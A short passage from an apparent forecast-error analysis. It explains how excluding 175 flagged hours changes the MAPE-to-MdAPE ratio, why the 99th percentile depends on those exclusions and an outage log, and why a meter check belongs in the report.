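Excluding the 175 flagged hours reduces the ratio of MAPE to MdAPE from 33 to 1.2, so those hours explain nearly all of the gap. The MdAPE hardly changes, so a reader who disagrees with the exclusions would still reach much the same conclusion about the typical error. But the 99th percentile depends heavily on the exclusions, and anyone who uses it to plan reserve capacity should look at the outage log first. The report also has to include the result of the meter check, because a meter that read 5% too low all year would distort both columns without widening the gap between them.
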